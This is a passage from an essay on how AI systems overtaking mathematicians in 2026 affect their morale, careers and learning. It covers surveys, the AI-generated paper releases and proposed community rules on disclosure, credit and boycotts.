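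Lee's complaint was about whether playing was still worth it. These studies can't resolve that, because they measure how well people play. After he retired in 2019, the records no longer included his moves. If other discouraged players had also left, the average quality of play could still have risen.

### A project that a company finished first

Mathematicians have faced superhuman competition for only months, so there is no long record to study. One of the first groups overtaken was a group of volunteers who were translating Viazovska's proofs about the tightest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions into Lean. Math, Inc. finished the job before they could.

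According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, the project began in 2023, when Sidharth Hariharan, a master's student in London, met Viazovska and they decided to do it together. They and some colleagues divided the work into many small tasks, and in June 2025 they opened a website where volunteers could reserve one. They set aside part of the project for a student's undergraduate thesis.

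That autumn Math, Inc. told them that its AI had finished some small pieces, and shared a few. Then the company stopped sending updates. Auguste Poiroux, who helped found it, says the team was too small to improve its system and help the volunteers at once, so it worked on the system. Later the company gave the system the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and was surprised when it produced the complete formal proof. For 24 dimensions the AI had only the published paper, and it produced about 120,000 lines of code.

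Hariharan said his group had "put a lot of work into it over two years". Poiroux said the company, in its excitement, had not fully considered the consequences and would be more careful in future. The company now works with Hariharan and other experts.

This is a clear case of what Danaher and Nyholm call an achievement gap. Viazovska had already made the discovery, so nobody lost that, but the volunteers lost the chance to finish what they had started, including the part meant for the thesis. They had also done some of the work behind the company's result. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu quotes Alex Kontorovich's point that the result "depended on substantial earlier human work", such as choosing the right definitions.

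Much of the hurt came from the company's silence, which was avoidable. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a group that was partway through a huge computation about the Monster group, an enormous object in algebra. An outsider called Aluna finished first, using 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster and a method that ChatGPT had generated. The group would have needed months just to develop the method. Aluna invited them to write the paper with him, and they accepted, so they had a share in the result even though they hadn't finished the problem themselves.

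### What young mathematicians said in the autumn

Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, wanted to write to their department about AI and drew up a questionnaire for their classmates. People passed it on, and by the time they published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* on 29 October, 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions had answered.

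Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives figures for both sides of the main questions:

| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics than in mid-July? | about 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenured job? | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more |
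| Do you like using AI for research? | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The survey has serious limits. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that it was voluntary and, by its authors' own account, does not represent mathematicians as a whole. Most of the answers came from the United States. People who are upset about AI are also more likely to fill in a form about it, so if contented people mostly ignored the questionnaire, the true figure could be well below 70%.

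The first question in the table didn't mention AI either, so some people may have been thinking of other troubles. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in America soon after the government disrupted research funding in early 2025. Barely half expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from what they recalled expecting six months earlier. Scientists can evidently become discouraged very quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. But the mathematicians were describing a change since July 2026, more than a year after the funding shock, and most of them separately said that AI had reduced their motivation, so AI was probably the main cause.

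People also often say they might leave a job and then stay in it. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to, while 56% were undecided. Most people who study mathematics leave academia anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that fewer than 1% of mathematics undergraduates spend their whole career there. Someone who already has a doctorate is much more likely to stay, but many of those 268 people would have left even without AI.

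DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that people chose mathematics mostly to understand a subject deeply and to create or enjoy something beautiful. Solving problems came third. More than half still said they would leave if the only work left were digesting and explaining proofs that AI had found. This is surprising, because people with these motives ought to mind least when a machine takes over the proofs.

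They may doubt that anyone would pay them for it. Some respondents asked which funding body would support large numbers of young people to tidy up after machines, and expected AI to do that job too before long. Another answer suggests they also want a kind of understanding they don't expect to get from reading. One respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound and you can walk across safely, but you won't know why the bridge had to be there, because you have never touched the rock in the valley.

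If that is typical, Gowers's division of mathematicians into problem solvers and theory builders is too simple for this group, because they say they want understanding and many think they get it by solving problems.

### Using tools they dislike

Hardly any of these young mathematicians had stopped working, and a great many used AI in their work. Among those who described how they used it, 85% used it to search the literature and 54% to prove particular results. Only 13% had got a complete proof from it.

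Most of the people who used AI for research said they didn't enjoy it, but DeepTech reports that more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of the 268 spent $200 a month, out of a student's or postdoc's income, on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. They feared falling behind colleagues who used it. If everyone has to use AI to keep up, nobody gains an advantage over the others.

The survey also gives some evidence of the secrecy Tao warned about. Several respondents said they had already begun to hide their ideas. They avoided discussing current work at conferences or online, and one precaution was to leave out the list of open questions that usually ends a paper.

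One research group described a visitor who came to discuss a problem the group had been working on for months. They explained their ideas at the blackboard, and everyone agreed to work on the problem without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete proof that an AI had written.

We can't tell how common this is from a handful of anonymous stories. But even a few such visitors can make a community secretive, because people who have heard about one will be careful with the next.

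Some students still had problems to think about, but less company than before while working on them. One doctoral student complained that when he took a question to his supervisor, the supervisor often told him to ask the AI. Professors sent other students AI proofs to check.

### The release of 6 October

Nearly everyone had answered the survey before OpenAI's October release. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, which resulted in 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, each covering roughly one problem.

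That is a success rate of about 9%, and some of the successes were partial. Leech and colleagues put the share of complete solutions at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. But the results covered 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more, which is not unusual for research at this level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a warning in the papers' accompanying notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

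The solutions were also cheap. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken thousands of agents and millions of dollars. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the new results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says the average one used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, cost between $100 and $1,000. A young mathematician choosing a problem for the next two years now has to wonder whether somebody will soon spend that much on it.

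Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Xiaolei Wu opened the section on his own field, group theory, and found nearly all its major open problems there. Nicholas Williams thought that human understanding must remain the goal, but he was sad for people who like solving problems, including himself. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to put in the years it takes to become good.

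Henry Wilton was angrier. He wrote that mathematicians had built up their open problems over decades or centuries, and that these problems gave the field its structure and long-term goals. He thought that if a company wanted to destroy the community, this would be a great way to do it.

Unlike some others, Roman Sauer did not feel robbed when he found that a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, appeared in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians must "radically expand our view of what a mathematician is and does".

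The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes fun of this by imagining the Cambridge professor G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of new formulas. Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. But Ramanujan's letters gave Hardy a collaborator and years of work, whereas Wilton complains that the October papers took work away.

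People who took the survey in September may well have become gloomier after seeing these papers and, six weeks later, the Riemann proof. The mood could also recover once people get used to the machines, as it seems to have done among Go players. Nobody has yet published a second survey to check.

### Practising with an AI tutor

If hard problems are worth attempting for what people learn from them, it matters whether people still attempt them when they can ask an AI for the answer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school and published the results in PNAS in 2025.

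In each of four lessons a teacher went over a topic in mathematics, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam with no books and no computer. The classes differed only in what help the pupils had while practising:

- Some had their textbook and notes.
- Some also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, much like the ordinary ChatGPT.
- Others had a version of the same chatbot with instructions to give hints and not answers. Teachers had supplied it with the solution to each problem and the mistakes that pupils tend to make.

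Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils with only their books, but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. For example, if pupils with only books had scored 40 out of 100 in practice and 60 on the exam, pupils with the ordinary chatbot would have scored 59 and 50, and pupils with the hint-giving version would have scored 91 and about 60.

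Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had just asked it for the answer. They did not think they had learned less. So the worry that people will skip the hard part is justified, at least for teenagers with a problem sheet to finish, and they may not notice that they are learning less.

The hint-giving version prevented nearly all of the harm, though pupils learned no more from it than from a textbook, however well they did during practice. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* concludes that teachers should steer the conversation towards reasoning and read the logs to see how pupils are thinking. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its designers barred it from giving answers.

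Reading an answer can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who got ChatGPT's explanations improved by 17%, and those who got no help improved by about 2%. Human tutors' explanations produced statistically similar gains to ChatGPT's. The Turkish pupils could have used their chatbot this way, by trying a problem first and then studying the explanation, but many didn't when left to themselves.

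A research student has chosen her subject and will spend years on it, so she has better reasons to do the work herself than a schoolchild in a ninety-minute lesson. But she may also have a deadline, a supervisor who tells her to ask the AI, and rivals who already have. In the Turkish school, practice scores no longer showed how much a pupil had learned, and a research student's list of theorems may also stop showing how much she has learned.

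### From games to research

The evidence from chess applies best to people who do mathematics for pleasure. Like most Chess.com members, someone who works on number puzzles on the train has been playing a game in Suits's sense from the start, and never expected to win money or be the best at anything.

Mathematicians can probably learn from a superhuman program, as Go professionals have, though perhaps not as much. Sauer, for example, may get a new idea from seeing where his trick reappeared. But a Go player can try a move, see at once how the program rates it, and try another, hundreds of times in an evening. A mathematician with a long machine proof gets much less practice from it, and may take weeks to find out whether she has understood the main idea.

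Money works very differently in the two cases. A sponsor who pays for a chess tournament wants to see people play, so a computer can't do the job more cheaply. A university that pays a mathematician wants teaching and research, and it may not care who or what finds the theorems. One respondent to the MIT survey put the choice from an administrator's point of view, as 40,000 dollars a year for a postdoc or 2,000 dollars' worth of AI for a professor. (The comparison leaves out the teaching, which DeepTech expects to protect jobs for a few more years.)

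Careers in mathematics also depend on being first. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call this an "ownership culture", in which a person's standing rests on priority and publications. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, writes that any one of July's big AI results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier. In chess, a computer's brilliant game doesn't stop anyone from winning the next day, but once a computer has proved a theorem, no person can be the first to prove it.

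Chess players can also agree to play without computers, because both of them are in the room and an arbiter is watching. The research group and its visitor made the same agreement, but the visitor broke it after a few days. Even if he had kept it, a company on another continent could have solved their problem without knowing about the agreement. In this respect research is more like correspondence chess, where computers are legal and a player who refuses to use one will probably lose.

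Some people at the top will leave regardless of what happens to everyone else. Lee stopped because he could never again be the best. Understanding AI reports that Tsimerman left for a job at OpenAI just after winning his Fields Medal. Both had already won the top prizes in their fields, but a graduate student who leaves now gives up the chance to find out how good she could have been.

Children who have taken up Go since 2016 have known from their first lesson that a machine would always beat them. The first students to choose mathematics knowing that machines will always be better at it will apply to universities this winter.

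## Rules proposed for keeping people in the work

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 drawing up rules for AI. The mildest ask an author to add a few lines to her paper saying which tools she used, and the strictest ask companies to keep their private models away from advanced problems altogether. Most of these rules let a machine solve whatever it can, and try to make sure that people end up understanding the solution. A few try to keep the solving itself for people, which is much harder to arrange. (The Fields medallists' declaration does neither, because it proposes no specific rules.)

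### Disclosure, attribution and human authors

In autumn 2025, about 60 researchers and policymakers met in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. They spent months arguing over a joint text. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) quotes one of them, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, who had never known so much debate "for such a short text". The group published the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

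It contains 23 recommendations, some for individual mathematicians and the rest for mathematical organisations, funders and policymakers. Tao quotes several of those for individuals in his August essay:

- Say which automated tools you used, in a section of the paper set aside for this.
- Look for the earlier work that made your result possible and credit it, since AI tools often fail to. If you can't trace it all, say so.
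- Give credit and responsibility to people, never to automated systems.
- Make the paper easier to review, with a formal proof where that is feasible.

None of these proposals prohibits using AI. The Next Web reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who prefers to think about mathematics without AI, endorsed the declaration. Tao, who uses AI, calls the declaration an excellent starting point.

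In Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ochigame suggests that disclosing AI use may be the easiest recommendation to put into practice. Many journals already have guidelines on this. Tao discloses in his own essay that he used AI to search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper.

Disclosure stops readers from mistaking a machine's work for a person's, but only if authors are honest. Tao thinks the field should avoid "at all costs" a situation where people hide their use of AI because they fear their colleagues' criticism. A disclosure rule also allows opaque proofs, since an author could comply by writing "an AI found this proof and I do not understand it."

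The attribution rule protects people like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose published ideas the machines build on. The authorship rule is meant to ensure that somebody takes responsibility if a proof turns out to be wrong, but the person who typed the prompt can hardly do that if nobody understands the proof. Some mathematicians have begun to share credit with machines. Rubinstein, for example, put Claude's name beside Alpöge's in the title of his report on the Riemann proof.

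The Leiden group wants governments to oversee the AI industry more closely and to build public computing facilities, so that mathematicians don't have to rely on companies' private systems. It also tells policymakers, "Don't believe the hype." That has turned out to be poor advice about mathematics, since AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within the next six months. The case for public computers is stronger than it was in June, because mathematicians now have much more to lose if a company refuses them access.

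### An expert-level talk

Tao goes further than the declaration. He thinks a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work.

Suppose an AI gives a postdoc a correct Lean proof of a conjecture. Under the Leiden rules, she could disclose the AI's role, credit the earlier work and submit the paper that week. Under Tao's rule, she would first have to understand the proof well enough to tell a specialist where it uses the assumption that a certain number is prime, which might take her months. She could still let the AI find the proof, because Tao's rule requires her to understand it but not to solve the problem herself.

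The rule also does less harm than it seems to. If journals refuse a proof, anyone can still download the Lean code, check it and rely on the theorem. But this also makes the rule weak, because a mathematician who wants to be known as the first to prove something can post the code online the same morning, as Alpöge did with the Riemann proof, and leave the talk for later. Journals, which are already short of referees, would also need people to judge whether authors understand their work.

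Tao therefore wants mathematicians to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about explaining, refereeing and teaching it. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a new proof has earned in the past. Mathematicians usually call an explanation motivated if it shows why anyone would think of each step.

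Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry reached similar conclusions when they met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they call on universities to change what they reward and on publications to make room for exposition, databases and interactive work. They want funders to put students and early-career mathematicians first. They think departments could make some of the changes to hiring and review immediately, but warn that this may mean more work for staff.

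These proposals address the fear, common in the MIT survey, that nobody will pay young people to explain what machines have proved. Calegari thinks mathematicians should concentrate on changes like these, because they have much more control over whom they hire and what they publish than over "trillion-dollar companies".

But one department can't do it alone. A student who spends two years on a beautiful explanation will apply for jobs at dozens of universities, and she needs most of them to have changed their rules by then. Committees would also have to tell her explanation from one an AI wrote in an afternoon. Tao's talk would help, since a few questions at the blackboard would show how much of the explanation was hers.

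### What mathematicians asked of the companies

In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they formed an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Wood and Martin Hairer. On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's first task was to advise on how to release the solutions.

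More than 600 people answered the group's request for views. It published its recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. A week later OpenAI released its 722 papers and said it had drawn on this advice. It followed some of it:

| What the group asked of AI companies | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Said it was important to continue |
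| Cite earlier work, and write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Did so for many, and promised more |
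| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems it had tried |
| Pay for people to work out what the proofs mean, and let independent institutions choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Nearly all of these requests are about understanding. The group wanted companies to do the citing and rewriting themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians. Calegari calls the October papers "atrociously written", though he admires some of their ideas. By 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) were inviting students, professors and enthusiasts, in *oai-math-revised*, to help rewrite the papers and complete their citations. Mathematicians will get better papers, but they will be doing work the group had asked the company to do.

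A company faces no penalty for ignoring the group. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, accepts that its role is purely advisory and that companies will try to use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians who refused to tell the companies how to do better could hardly complain about what they did. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards "if they had been interested in the slightest". The October release gives each of them some support, because OpenAI followed the advice that was easy to follow but rejected the request that would have stopped the work.

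OpenAI did not promise to give mathematicians time to finish their own projects, to hold back a solution, or to share credit for one. The closest it had come to a delay was in the Navier–Stokes affair, when, according to Buckmaster, it offered to publish a day after he did.

The advisory group also asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible. This is consistent with its request that they stop testing, because keeping a solution secret can't give anyone back the chance to find it first. The request to stop testing covers only private models. If every mathematician could use the same model as the company, the group's objection would no longer apply, even though a machine might still do all the solving.

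On 5 September, three days before OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of the first to solve an open problem. The companies would still have something to compete for, and mathematicians would get something they could use. The winner would be hard to judge, because Lean can certify a solution overnight but no program can certify an insight, and a company could call almost anything an insight.

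### Refusing to help

The founders of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) see AI as a threat to mathematical understanding and think mathematicians have an obligation to act. The day after OpenAI's October release, AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI" and called the release "a demonstration of power". It also pointed out that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's first request.

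According to AHM's *Members*, everyone who joins makes two public commitments:

1. Not to work for commercial AI companies, which covers technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation and publicity.
2. Not to publish mathematical writing that an AI model generated, including referee reports and lecture notes.

Members who don't use AI to find proofs, explore examples or pose questions can also join an "AI-free caucus". Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reports that the association had 1,008 members on 21 October, up from 808 earlier in the month, and that 654 of them did not use AI in their research. The rest can still let an AI find a proof, as long as they write it up themselves.

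The writing rule probably helps understanding, because it is hard to write out an argument in your own words without learning some of it. It also conflicts with the advisory group's request that companies have their models write readable versions of proofs, since no member of the association could publish those versions as her own. A member might also wonder whether rewriting OpenAI's papers as a volunteer counts as labour for the company.

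The boycott seems unlikely to slow OpenAI down much. Most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, so the company needed very little outside help. It has more need for respected mathematicians to tell the public that a result matters, as nine did for the unit distance disproof. But nobody had to explain that the Riemann hypothesis was important, and Lean could confirm the proof without anyone's endorsement. The boycott is also small. Hairer wrote in September that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the medallists' declaration, about eight times as many as had joined the association a month later.

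The commitments may still be worth making, because a member can keep her own work free of AI whatever OpenAI does, and she can use the public list to find others who want to work that way.

### Puzzles and classrooms

Rules that reserve solving for people work best when everyone affected has agreed to them. Advent of Code, a set of programming puzzles that Eric Wastl has published every December since 2015, used to have a global leaderboard for the first 100 people to solve each puzzle. Wastl asked players not to let AI solve a puzzle until that day's board was full. He had no way to enforce this, and in 2025 he removed the global leaderboard.

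Wastl explained on the site that the leaderboard had become a great source of stress for him and for many players. Some people had taken it so seriously that they attacked the site's servers, and others had wrongly concluded from their slow times that they were bad programmers. He didn't give AI as the reason, though he complained of people going far outside the spirit of the contest, which could include using AI. Separately, he advises against having AI solve the puzzles, and compares it to sending a friend to the gym in your place.

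Whatever his reasons, the change made cheating with AI much less of a problem. Someone who has a machine solve the puzzle can no longer take another player's place in a public ranking. Friends and colleagues can still race one another on private leaderboards, where they know who is playing.

Teachers can also require students to solve problems themselves. Tao thinks it will be crucial to restrict AI "quite tightly" in training young mathematicians, because the purpose of homework is to learn, not to produce correct answers. The Turkish school experiment supports his view. Such a rule protects learning, and nobody loses an answer because the teacher already has it.

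### Keeping machines off research problems

Open problems are different, because the people who might want the answer have not all agreed to wait. If the leading AI companies promised to keep their models off a list of a hundred great problems, each would have to trust the others, and a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. A company that kept its promise could lose a famous result, and the publicity, to one that didn't.

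The promise would also have to cover the companies' customers. The outsider who overtook the Monster group team used a method from ChatGPT and needed no permission from OpenAI. To enforce the list, a company would have to make its models refuse to discuss certain mathematics, but a determined user could still ask about one lemma at a time without naming the problem. Many users would have a good reason to do so, because they would need the answer for their own theorems or for work in engineering or medicine.

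Somebody would also have to choose which problems to reserve. In a thread on 8 September, Tao (2026) answered the objection that mathematicians can always invent more problems. He compared mathematicians to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for some absurdly distant digit of π, but very few problems are both within reach and likely to teach people anything. Those are the problems worth reserving, and also the ones a company would most like to solve.

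A more modest rule might keep AI from working on a doctoral student's thesis problem for two years. But to claim that protection, she would have to tell every AI company what she was working on.
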